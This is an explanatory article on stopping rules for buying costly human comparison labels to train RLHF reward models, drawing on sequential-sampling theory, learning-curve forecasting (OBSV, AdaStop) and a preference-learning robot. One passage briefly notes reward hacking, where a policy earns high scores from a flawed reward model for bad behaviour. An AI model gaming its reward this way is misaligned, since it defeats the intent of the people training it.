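# When to Stop Collecting Costly Human Feedback for Training a Reward Model

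## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what a stopping rule weighs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it where they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the results. The system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first applied RLHF to control tasks and later to summarising texts and following instructions, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of a longer sequence used in current language models, called post-training, which also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on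 tasks whose answers a program can check.

Each comparison costs money and takes people's time, and a developer can nearly always buy another. With too few, the reward model scores bad behaviour highly. Past some point, more comparisons would not change what the system does. Finding that point is a problem in sequential sampling, a branch of statistics that goes back to Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

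### From comparisons to a policy

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. The first is to collect feedback. People look at samples from the model in training, typically two replies to the same prompt, and mark the better one. Each mark is called a comparison, or label. The paper treats it as a function of the person, the sample and random noise, which allows for lapses of attention. In the second step, developers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters that minimise the total prediction error over all the comparisons, usually with a penalty against over-fitting. The third step trains the policy, which here is the language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its average score from the reward model, often with a penalty for drifting far from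 the starting model. Teams repeat these steps several times, so they repeatedly face the choice between stopping and buying more labels.

The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to judgements. In the form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives, with r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

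An output that scores 1.1 points above its rival should win 75% of comparisons. Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation by finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two scores, so no number of comparisons can determine their absolute level. Comparisons reveal the size of a gap only when people disagree. If they split three to one on a pair, the gap is about 1.1, but if they all agree, it could be any large value.

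### What a label costs, and what it buys

Lambert estimates that collecting human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and the data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. Teams discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality, and he thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. A team that discards a third of its labels pays 50% more for each label it keeps. Collection can also be slow, because buyers have to book annotators weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and code. Stockpiling comparisons doesn't solve this, because they work best on outputs from the current model or a close relative of it. Teams therefore often have to decide whether to buy another batch rather than another label.

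The benefit of collecting more comparisons is harder to measure than the cost, because accuracy on held-out comparisons, closeness to the true reward, and the quality of the final policy can each improve without the others.

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons, set aside from training, on which the reward model picks the same winner as the human judge. It is the usual measure of a reward model. One main reason, according to Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, is that it needs only preference labels, not the true reward. Nobody has the true reward for a chatbot, so researchers who want to study how closely a reward model matches it have to run simulations, usually by treating a strong existing reward model as the true reward.

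Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ran such a simulation. They relabelled a public set of comparisons with the stand-in truth and trained five reward models, whose accuracy on the policy's own outputs ranged from 59% to 66%. They then built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave outputs very similar scores. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained the same language model against each reward model. The perfectly accurate one raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate ones. Policy-gradient training shifts probability towards outputs that score above the policy's average, so it makes slow progress when likely outputs all score nearly the same. In these runs, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's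 own outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is useless. Over longer training, less accurate reward models are more prone to reward hacking, where the policy gets high scores for bad behaviour. If the developer instead skips reinforcement learning and picks the highest-scoring of several samples, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

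A reward model that is closer to the true reward does not always train a better policy. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that some errors help. If the policy often produces a mediocre output, scoring that output correctly can keep the policy stuck on it for a long time, while scoring it too low moves the policy away from it.

Full-scale training provides similar evidence. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three standard accuracy benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. Both reward models were language models that write out reasons before naming a winner. On one benchmark, the reasons behind correct verdicts were unsound 59% of the time for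 the reward model whose policy collapsed, against 40% for the other. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but other papers report related results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that benchmark scores track reward-model quality overall, but that a higher score doesn't reliably lead to a better policy. In the experiments of *RewardBench 2* (2025), which used 17 reward models, results fell significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts.

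Whether the accuracy curve is flat or rising is therefore only weak evidence of whether more comparisons would help the policy. The theory of stopping also assumes that someone can state the loss from a wrong choice, which is the least certain input for a reward model.

### The stopping principle

Some vocabulary is needed first. The learner's posterior is its set of probabilities over the possible reward functions, given the feedback so far. Regret is the reward lost by not acting as well as possible. The value of information is the expected improvement in the final decision from more feedback, before subtracting what the feedback costs. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* derive it as a difference between two expectations:

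value of information = E[ max over d of E(U(d) | X) ] − max over d of E(U(d))

Here d is any available decision, U(d) is its payoff, and X is the answer not yet seen. The first term is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the answer, and the second is the expected payoff of choosing now. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when no possible answer would change the choice.

Now write S for the expected regret of committing at once, c for the cost of a label, and W for the lowest total of expected regret and future label costs that any plan can reach. Then

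W(now) = min{ S(now), c + E[W(after the next label)] }

and the learner should stop only if S(now) is no larger than the other term. Money already spent appears in neither, so it has no weight. Because W takes in every way of carrying on, including plans that stop early on some answers and run long on others, the condition amounts to this: stop only if no plan for further labels is worth its expected cost.

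Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, characterised the best rule for such problems and solved the case of two actions explicitly. The rule is usually computed by backward induction. This method assumes that the learner must stop after k labels, finds the best choice at that point, then at k − 1, and so on back to the start. The calculation is then extended to larger and larger k. With two hypotheses and a constant cost per label, the best rule is a pair of thresholds on the posterior probability of one hypothesis. The learner keeps buying labels while that probability lies between the thresholds, and stops and chooses a hypothesis once it falls outside them.

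Full backward induction takes a lot of computation for anything as large as a reward model, so many practical methods approximate it. A one-step rule replaces W with S on the right-hand side and so assumes the next label will be the last. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, call the one-step value the knowledge gradient and note that choosing by it is optimal when exactly one measurement remains. The rule can be suboptimal when more than one remains.

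### A case where one label is worth nothing

A developer must choose between behaviours A and B. A has an 80% posterior probability of being better, a wrong choice loses L, and each label is right 75% of the time. Choosing A now has an expected regret of 0.2L.

A developer who is 80% confident that A is better than B can buy one more label, which has a 75% chance of being correct. If the label favours A, confidence in A rises to 92%. The label favours B with probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35, and confidence in A then falls to 0.2/0.35, or 57%. The developer picks A either way, so the label has no value for the decision. A stopping rule based on information gain would still give it some value, because it removes about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average. In general, a single label cannot change the developer's choice if their confidence in that choice is higher than the label's reliability.

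Two labels for B are enough to change the choice from A to B. The chance that A is better and both labels favour B is 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.05. The chance that B is better and both labels favour it is 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1125. Given two labels for B, the probability that B is better is therefore 69%. Switching to B reduces this case's contribution to the expected loss by 0.0625L, from 0.1125L to 0.05L. After any other pair of labels, A is still more likely to be better.

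A developer who orders both labels together breaks even at 0.031L per label. Buying the second label only if the first favours B is better because it saves the same amount with an average of 1.35 labels instead of two, so it pays whenever a label costs less than about 0.046L. Buying labels until A leads by one or B leads by three saves 0.115L with an average of 2.12 labels, so it pays up to a price of about 0.054L per label, above which no plan is worth starting.

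The one-step rule would have stopped this developer before the first label, even if each label cost a thousandth of L. But after a first label for B, the second is worth 0.0625L/0.35, or about 0.18L. The rule would then approve buying it at any price up to that value, which is nearly four times the price per label at which the two-label plan breaks even.

Labels ordered in advance, as a fixed batch, show how uneven the returns are:

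| Labels in the batch | Value of the batch | Added by the last label | Value per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.063L | 0.063L | 0.031L |
| 3 | 0.072L | 0.009L | 0.024L |
| 4 | 0.107L | 0.035L | 0.027L |
| 5 | 0.114L | 0.007L | 0.023L |

This arithmetic assumes that labelling errors are independent. Casper and colleagues point out that mistakes can correlate across annotators, for instance when the instructions lead everyone to prefer evasive answers. If a second annotator always repeats the first one's mistakes, the second label in the two-label plan adds no information.

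### Increasing returns to information

The flat start is a 1984 result of Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, state that if the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, and the information is not entirely useless, its returns must increase over some range. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why the first amount can be worth nothing. With finitely many actions, each is best over a whole region of beliefs, so evidence too weak to move a belief out of its region leaves the action unchanged.

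Whitmeyer also shows that the result depends on how information is measured. If the decision-maker can pick the most useful experiment of a given size, measured by how far beliefs move on average, the first unit always has positive value. In the example, the most useful small experiment would usually reveal nothing and occasionally reveal almost everything. Human labels sometimes come in roughly that form. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares a crowd whose labels are right 75% of the time with an expert pool that returns a blank nine times in ten and otherwise a label that is right 99.9% of the time. In the 80% example, one draw from the expert pool is worth about 0.02L, while one crowd label is worth zero. The flat start therefore depends partly on the source of the labels, and a developer facing it can change the source as well as the quantity.

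The value of extra measurements also depends on noise. Powell and Ryzhov work through a case with normally distributed measurements, in which an option is five units behind the current best. With measurement noise of 1.0, each extra measurement adds less than the one before. With noise of 2.5, the first few add almost nothing, then the total value climbs before levelling off, in an S-curve. Powell and Ryzhov write that the S-curve always arises when a measurement has only two outcomes, as a plain comparison does. The first label can still have some value. With a prior of 70% instead of 80%, it is worth 0.05L, though the second adds more, 0.075L.

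*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) shows that, when choosing the best of several options, the value of information is "eventually concave". Each further measurement can add more value than the last at first, but returns diminish once each option has enough measurements. The paper also finds that with many identical options, it is often better to ignore some completely than to spread the measurements evenly. When labels are noisy and each pair is a separate decision, this is a reason against buying one label on each of a great many pairs. The reason is weaker for a reward model, which generalises from one pair to others, so one label bears on many choices at once and could probably change some of them.

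The one-step rule is safe in what *Sequential Decisions* calls the monotone case, where once one more label is not worth its price, no later answer can make a further label worth buying. Stopping at that moment is then optimal, subject to some bounds on gains and losses. The 80% example is not monotone, because buying one more label is worthless at first but worthwhile after a first label for B. To handle such cases, Powell and Ryzhov compute the value of a run of n measurements, divide by n, and use the n with the highest average. In the table above, the highest average is 0.031L per label, at two labels, so a developer using this method would have bought labels at any price below 0.031L.

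### Cost against benefit, a confidence target, or a fixed budget

Stopping rules differ in what the developer needs to know to use them. A cost–benefit rule applies the principle directly, so it requires both the price of a label and the loss from a mistake. A confidence target doesn't require the price. The developer buys labels until the probability that the loss is below some limit reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. With a fixed budget, the developer only needs to know how much money is available, then spends it and acts on the result.

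A confidence target suits a developer who cannot quantify the loss from a mistake but can say which mistakes are unacceptable. It has strong support in the two-hypothesis case because Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that Wald's two-threshold test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error rates at least as low. But the target doesn't account for whether the labels are worth buying. Suppose each label costs 0.1L in the 80% example. Under a cost–benefit rule, the developer chooses A immediately. A 95% target requires A to lead by two labels or B by four, which takes 4.4 labels on average and costs 0.44L, more than double the 0.2L that perfect information could save.

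A weakness of cost–benefit rules is that they depend on the prior. With a prior of 80%, the first label has no value, but with a prior of 70% it does. *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) studies a version for developers who do not trust any prior. For a choice between two treatments with costly sampling, its rule minimises the worst-case regret, including sampling costs.

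A fixed budget is the easiest to administer, and vendor contracts encourage it, but it doesn't allow stopping early and saving the labels for harder cases. Li and Liu measured the effect on accuracy with their crowd, whose labels are each correct 75% of the time, and two equally likely answers. Buying exactly twenty labels and taking the majority gives the wrong answer 0.9% of the time. Buying until one answer leads by about ten, which also takes twenty labels on average, is wrong 0.0017% of the time. The gain comes from moving labels from questions where the evidence is strong early to those where it is still mixed after twenty.

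## Forecasting the learning curve to decide when to stop labelling

A cost–benefit rule needs an estimate of how much the next label will improve the model. A developer can get this estimate by extending the learning curve. If a model's error rate fell from 20% to 12% and then to 9% as labels were added, the developer can project the next few points and stop once the projected improvement is worth less than the labels would cost. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, lists uses of this idea in machine translation and medicine. In an early explicit treatment, *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn, 2007) defines the cost to minimise, derives a stopping rule from it, and compares the rule with the best stopping point in hindsight. The paper studies classifiers, so each label is the correct class of one example rather than a comparison.

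### Error plus the cost of the labels

The objective adds two terms:

total cost after t labels = expected error rate + γt

Here γ is the cost of one label, expressed as an equivalent increase in the error rate. At γ = 0.001, a label is worth buying only if it lowers the error rate by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Few developers think in those units. *Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021) restates the objective in money, as error rate × m × n plus the total cost of labelling, where m is the cost of one wrong prediction and n is the number of predictions the model will make in its lifetime. Dividing by mn shows that γ is the price of a label divided by mn. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads 336,000 mammograms in a year, a mistake costs $10,742 on average, and a radiologist's label costs $13.60, so γ is about 0.000000004. In another, an advertiser makes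 2,000 predictions at $20 a mistake and pays $1 per label, so γ is 0.000025. Although each label costs nearly fourteen times as much for the mammograms, γ is more than 6,000 times smaller because the model makes far more predictions and each mistake costs far more.

### Comparing "stop now" with up to K more labels

Write e(t) for the expected error after t labels. The simplest comparison is between stopping now and buying k more labels as a block. Stopping is right if, for every k up to some limit K,

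e(t) − e(t + k) ≤ kγ

A learner that buys labels singly does not have to commit to a block, because it can stop partway if the early labels are discouraging. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn allow for this with a recursion. Let V₀ be the expected error on stopping at once. Then

V_K(now) = min{ e(now), γ + E[V_{K−1}(after the next label)] }

and the learner stops when the first term is no larger than the second. This is the general stopping recursion with error in place of regret and a horizon of K labels. With K = 1 it becomes the one-step rule.

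If the learning curve is known and each label adds less than the one before, deciding when to stop is a monotone case, so looking one label ahead is enough. But the curve is not known in advance, and a surprising label can raise the forecast of how much further labels would add, so looking one label ahead may not be enough.

*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) proves the same principle for experiments in general. In its simplest case, an experimenter measures one unknown quantity with normally distributed noise, and the payoff is the information gained minus the cost of the measurements. At a cost of 0.25 per measurement, the payoff is 1.95 after one measurement, 2.05 after two, 2.00 after three and 1.89 after four. Stopping after two is best, but stopping one measurement earlier or later lowers the payoff by less than 5%. At a cost of 0.5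 per measurement, stopping after one is best.

### How OBSV forecasts the next gain

Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn's practical algorithm, OBSV, starts with a large set of candidate learning curves and a prior probability for each. The curves come from three families, each with some support from learning theory. In the square-root family, error falls roughly as 1/√t, which is typical when labels are noisy. In the hyperbolic family, it falls roughly as 1/t, which is typical when labels are clean and the model can fit them perfectly. In the exponential family, each label removes a constant fraction of the remaining error, which is typical in favourable cases where the learner chooses its own examples. Each family has unknown constants, so the algorithm includes a separate curve for each of many possible values.

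Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw an unlabelled example at random and have the current classifier predict its class.
2. Buy the label and record whether the prediction was wrong.
3. Multiply each curve's probability by the chance that curve gave to this outcome, and rescale so that the probabilities add to one.
4. Add the example to the training set and retrain.
5. Average the curves, weighted by their probabilities, to forecast the error now and after the next k labels.
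6. Stop if the forecast fall in error is no more than kγ. Otherwise start another round.

The stopping condition in step 6 of the printed algorithm has its inequality reversed. A learner following it would stop when more labels were worth their cost and keep buying them when they weren't. The rule as stated here matches the paper's earlier equation comparing stopping with collecting k more labels, its general version of the algorithm, and a variant in its discussion section. It also fits the experiments, in which the learner stopped later as labels got cheaper.

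Step 3 needs many predictions to distinguish between curves. Suppose one curve puts the current error at 10% and another at 5%. A wrong prediction doubles the odds in favour of the 10% curve, while a correct one lowers them by only about 5%, so it takes about 13 correct predictions to cancel one mistake. Early in a run, the forecast therefore depends mostly on the prior.

How much the family matters depends on the price of labels. Take three curves that all give 10% error at 100 labels, with the exponential one starting from 50%. If a developer knew which curve was true, the best stopping points would be roughly these:

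| γ | Square-root | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63 labels | 100 | 130 |
| 0.0001 | 292 | 316 | 273 |
| 0.00001 | 1,357 | 1,000 | 416 |

At the middle price, the three curve families give nearly the same stopping point, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. At the lowest price, their stopping points differ by a factor of more than three. A developer who assumes the exponential curve and stops at 416 labels when the true curve is square-root pays about 30% more in total than necessary. One who assumes the square-root curve when the true curve is exponential pays nearly three times the minimum, almost all of it for labels that added nothing.

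### How close the stops came to the best in hindsight

Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn first tried OBSV on an artificial problem with ten classes and γ = 0.001. The total cost was lowest near 200 labels, and the algorithm stopped fairly close to that point. Its early forecasts were poor, partly because of the prior and partly because a real error curve is much more jagged than the smooth average the algorithm models.

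The main tests used two public datasets, one of 569 breast-cancer cases and one of 4,601 emails marked as spam or not. The classifier was AdaBoost, which here combined 100 weak rules. The experimenters made 15 runs on the cancer data and 9 on the spam data, at label prices from 0.9 down to 0.0000001, and at zero. For each run, they used the stopping point that minimised the cost on a separate test set as the benchmark.

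As labels got cheaper, OBSV's stopping times grew at a similar rate to the benchmark's, but OBSV stopped earlier on average. Above γ = 0.03 it stopped at once, because the gain forecast from the prior alone was too small. In most runs on the spam data, OBSV's extra cost over the benchmark was less than about half the benchmark's cost. On the cancer data, the corresponding limit was two to five times the benchmark's cost.

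The benchmark has an unfair advantage, however, because it picks the lowest point of a jagged curve using the same test set that scores it. It therefore benefits from chance dips that no forecast could predict. The cancer test sets also held only about 190 cases each, so the smallest measurable change in error was about half a percentage point. At label prices below that, it was hard to tell from the data whether a stop was right. The spam results are therefore better evidence, though they come from only nine runs on one dataset.

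A bias towards early stopping is also hard to detect during a run, because a learner that stops early never collects the labels that would show it should have continued. Cheng and Huan met this problem when training a stopping policy for a mobile sensor that searches for the source of a pollutant. With a penalty of 0.5 per measurement, ordinary training produced a policy that stopped after about 2.4 measurements. When they forced long runs early in training, the resulting policy stopped after slightly more than three and earned a substantially higher reward.

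### Why some labels must be drawn at random

The learning curve describes error on the whole population of examples. Active query selection picks unusual examples, often those nearest the boundary between two classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. If the true error is 5% but the error near the boundary is 30%, curves updated only on boundary cases will greatly overestimate how much the learner can still improve. The estimated slope can also be wrong, because the selected examples can get harder or easier during the run while the population stays the same.

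Other biases can hide this one. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that selecting difficult examples inflates the measured error, while measuring error on examples the model has already trained on deflates it. The two biases partly cancel, which may be harmless for training, but a stopping rule depends on the actual error. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) gives weights that remove the selection bias, but they work only if every example had some chance of being selected. They therefore cannot correct the bias from a method that always picks the example closest to the boundary.

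Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn instead tested a mixed scheme that collects one boundary label for each random label and uses only the random labels to update the curves. Mixing sped up learning. The lowest test error came at about 1,300 labels on the spam data, compared with 2,400 with random labels alone, and at about 180 compared with 260 on the cancer data. But when OBSV was used to choose the stopping point, the total cost under mixed sampling was equal to that under random sampling or only slightly lower, and most of the differences were not significant.

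Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan (2020), in *Minimum Cost Active Labeling*, use entirely separate images for testing and training. Their system pays people to label a random 5% of the images as a test set and chooses its training images actively. It fits a curve to the test errors and stops when the predicted total cost, including retraining, no longer falls. Either method has the overhead of labelling random examples. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues left OBSV out of their comparison of stopping rules partly because of this overhead, since a model learns less from a random example than from a well-chosen one.

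### When no assumed curve fits

The update in step 3 can only redistribute probability among the curves the developer supplied. If all of them are wrong, it converges on the least bad one and can still give it a high probability. Every curve in OBSV's three families falls steadily, with shrinking gains. If a real curve went flat and then dropped sharply, the algorithm would stop on the flat stretch, and if it turned upwards, the algorithm would pay for labels that make the classifier worse.

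*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how common such shapes are on 72 carefully chosen tabular datasets. About 14% of the learning curves either rose somewhere or broke the pattern of diminishing returns by a statistically significant amount. The rate depended heavily on the type of model, at 1.9% for gradient boosting, a relative of the classifier in the OBSV experiments, and 28% for a simple neural network. Standardising the inputs removed most of the neural network's misshapen curves but helped few other models. The typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times as large on misshapen curves as on well-behaved ones. Reward models are much larger networks trained on text, so these percentages do not transfer directly, but they are a reason to compare each forecast with the results from the next batch before relying on it again.

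Even a suitable curve can give a bad stopping point, because a small error in its slope becomes a large error in the number of labels. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) simulated developers who must reach a target accuracy on an image task. The usual method, which fits one power law and buys the amount of data it predicts, missed the target more than 30% of the time in 15 of 18 settings. The paper's alternative refits the curve to many resampled versions of the data to get a probability distribution for the amount required. It then weighs the price of data against a penalty for missing the target.

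When only one purchase is allowed, the solution is to keep adding data until the chance that the next item is the one that reaches the target falls to the item's price divided by the penalty for missing the target. For images at $1 each and a penalty of $1 million, that chance is one in a million. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method that relied on a single power law missed its targets 99% of the time with one purchase and 56% with five. The method that kept the uncertainty in its forecast missed them 37% of the time with one purchase and 2% with five. When it succeeded with five purchases, it spent on average 10% more than the minimum.

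### Stopping at cost over value

Most stopping rules for labelling do not account for price. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 rules based on signs such as predictions that no longer change, and only six stopped in every test. Rules that stopped late did best in the mammogram example and quicker ones in the advertising example, so a developer still has to know the costs to choose a rule. *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) accounts for price with a market in which a buyer accepts a label only if its price per unit of improvement is low enough.

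*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler cost-based rule to a different problem, testing a finished image classifier. The tester buys true labels for the images the classifier is least sure about and counts its mistakes. If a label costs c and each mistake found is worth v, the next label is worth v times the probability p that it reveals a mistake, so the tester stops when p falls to c/v. This is optimal if p never rises again, the same diminishing-returns condition that makes a one-step rule safe. AdaStop can estimate p directly as the share of mistakes among the last 20 labels, whereas OBSV has to infer a small change in error from a fitted curve.

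In the main test, on 10,000 images with c = 1 and v = 20, the break-even threshold was 5%. AdaStop collected 2,348 labels and found 945 of the 1,196 mistakes, for a net value of 16,552, compared with 13,920 for labelling everything. But a cruder rule, which stopped after 50 labels in a row without a mistake, had a net value of 18,272. It collected about 940 more labels than AdaStop and found 133 more mistakes, so about 14% of the extra labels revealed a mistake, nearly three times the threshold.

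AdaStop stopped early because it estimates the mistake rate over a window of only 20 labels. The estimate moves in steps of 5 percentage points, so any threshold up to 5% means "stop after 20 labels without a mistake". At a true rate of 14%, any given run of 20 labels has about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes, and the rule checks again after every label. The problem is clearest when the tester picks images at random. The mistake rate then stays near 12% and each label is worth 2.4 times its price, so the right decision is to label everything. AdaStop stopped after about 1% of the images, even though its threshold was correct, because the estimate was noisy and a single low reading ends labelling for good.

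Adapting the stopping point to each run does not always help much. In *When, Where, How* (2026), a rule that stopped when information gain fell below a threshold did only slightly better than stopping every run at the same fraction of its budget. The difference was at most 0.010 in κ, a measure of accuracy corrected for chance.

### What carries over to a reward model

The objective, the recursion, and the procedure of testing on a label before training on it all apply to comparisons without modification. A developer can draw a pair of outputs at random, have the reward model predict the winner, buy the comparison, and record whether the prediction matches it. AdaStop's threshold suits the related task of finding failures in a finished reward model, where each failure found is valuable in itself.

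The price γ is much harder to set. Each mistake a classifier makes has a cost, so m and n can at least be estimated. A reward model's mistakes matter only through their effect on the policy trained with it, and the simulation by Razin and colleagues showed how loosely the two can be related. If a developer could say that one percentage point of accuracy was worth $10,000, a comparison costing 50 cents would set γ at 0.0000005, but there is no reliable way to estimate what a percentage point is worth.

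The curves also need to level off well above zero error, because a perfect reward model still disagrees with a quarter of the human judgements when two outputs differ by 1.1 points. Curves that fall to zero would forecast impossible gains. Adding a floor to each curve solves this in principle, but it takes many data points to tell a floor from a slow decline, and a contract delivered in six weekly batches supplies about six. Published data curves for other language-model reward models could inform the prior. The number of labels is also an unreliable horizontal axis, because labels differ in quality. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement.

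OBSV also assumes that random examples keep coming from the same source, but each round of reinforcement learning changes the outputs that the reward model has to score. A flat curve on last month's outputs is weak evidence about this month's, so the developer has to restart the estimate, or at least discount the old points, whenever the policy changes substantially.

A developer can avoid deciding what a gain in reward model accuracy is worth by forecasting the quality of the trained policy, which is what the developer cares about. The developer trains a policy from the reward model at several label counts, has people judge the policies, and extrapolates the resulting curve. Each point on the curve requires a full training run and more human judgements, and confirming a small difference between two policies takes a great many judgements, so the method makes sense mainly for deciding whether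 to collect large batches of labels.

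## A robot that stops asking when a question costs more than it tells

A household robot that is learning one person's preferences may be able to ask only a few dozen questions, too few to fit a learning curve. Instead, it can calculate before each question how much information the answer is likely to give about those preferences. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this calculation both to choose questions and to decide when to stop. The robot subtracts a cost from the expected information of every available question and asks the one with the highest net value, stopping when that value is negative.

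They also offer a proof that this is the best time to stop, but the proof works for a robot that fixes its list of questions in advance. Their robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, so the rule can make it stop too early.

### A posterior over what the person wants

The robot scores each trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of movements, with a weighted sum of features:

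R(ξ) = ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + ω₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the trajectory, the designer chooses the features Φ, and the weights ω describe the person. In the paper's driving simulator, the four features measure the car's speed, its heading, how well it keeps to its lane and how close it comes to another car. A nervous passenger and one in a hurry would weight the same features differently.

A question shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. After each answer, the robot updates its posterior over the weights with Bayes' rule:

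P(ω | answer) ∝ P(answer | ω) × P(ω)

The Bradley–Terry formula gives P(answer | ω). In some of the experiments, the person can also answer "about equal", with a probability that depends on δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can notice. At δ = 1, the usual setting in the experiments, someone who sees two equally good trajectories says "about equal" 46% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

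Planning the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the robot looks only at the next one.

### Robot uncertainty minus human uncertainty

Volume removal, a popular earlier method, roughly amounts to asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Suppose the robot knows only that the person's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, because the answer would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under this method, although the answer reveals nothing.

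Information gain corrects the fault by subtracting a second kind of uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | ω) ]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, given its posterior. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the person's weights exactly, so it measures how unsure the person is. Some simple cases show how the two terms interact:

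| Question | Robot uncertainty | Human uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All likely weights favour the same option, at 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Half the posterior favours each option, at 75% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Half the posterior favours each option, at 95% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The best questions are therefore ones the person can answer easily but the robot can't yet predict. The second row shows that ease alone is not enough when the robot already knows what the person will say.

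To compute the gain, the robot draws a sample of weight vectors, typically 100, from its posterior and works out how a person with each set of weights would answer. It repeats this for every candidate question. Most of the experiments used 500,000 candidates, each a pair of randomly generated trajectories.

### Subtracting the cost

Each question Q has a cost c(Q), and the robot looks for the question with the highest net value:

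V = max over Q of [ information gain of Q − c(Q) ]

Under the stopping theorem, the robot should stop if and only if V is negative. If the best available question yields 0.3 bits and costs 0.1, the robot asks it. Once the best question yields only 0.08 bits at the same cost, the robot stops.

The cost can vary between questions. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it could reflect the time a person needs to answer, the number of similar questions they have already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot can then choose a lower-cost question even if it provides slightly less information.

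### The proof, line by line

The proof that stopping is right when V is negative shows that any list of n further questions, Q₁ to Qₙ, with answers q₁ to qₙ, has a negative net value as a whole.

1. The net value of the list is the information from all the answers together, I(q₁, …, qₙ; ω), minus the total cost.
2. The chain rule of information theory splits the first part into I(q₁; ω) + I(q₂; ω | q₁) + … + I(qₙ; ω | q₁, …, qₙ₋₁). Each term is what one answer adds to the answers before it.
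3. Each of these terms is no larger than the information that the same question would yield if the robot asked it now. Earlier answers make later ones easier to predict on average, which lowers the robot's uncertainty, and they leave the person's own uncertainty unchanged.
4. The net value of each question asked now is at most V, so the net value of the list is at most nV, which is negative.

The other half of the theorem is that asking the best question and then stopping is better than stopping at once if V is positive, and equally good if V is zero.

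Step 4 assumes that asking a question later never costs less than asking it now. That is a safe assumption if people get tired of answering, but not if the main cost is interrupting them. Suppose an interruption costs 0.5 bits, each question adds 0.1 bits to the cost, and each of two unrelated questions yields 0.5 bits. The first question alone has a net value of −0.1 bits, so the robot stops, even though asking both during one interruption would have a net value of +0.3 bits.

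### Why the proof does not cover a robot that adapts

Step 3 holds on average over the earlier answers, but it may not hold for every answer. One reply can make the next question far more informative than it was at the start, as long as other replies make it less informative. With a fixed list, the robot asks every question regardless of the replies, so only the average matters. A robot that adapts can ask the next question only after the replies that made it valuable, and skip it after the others.

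The proof relies on submodularity, which is diminishing returns for fixed lists of questions. A robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers needs a stronger property. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) defines it as the condition that a question's expected benefit never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are.

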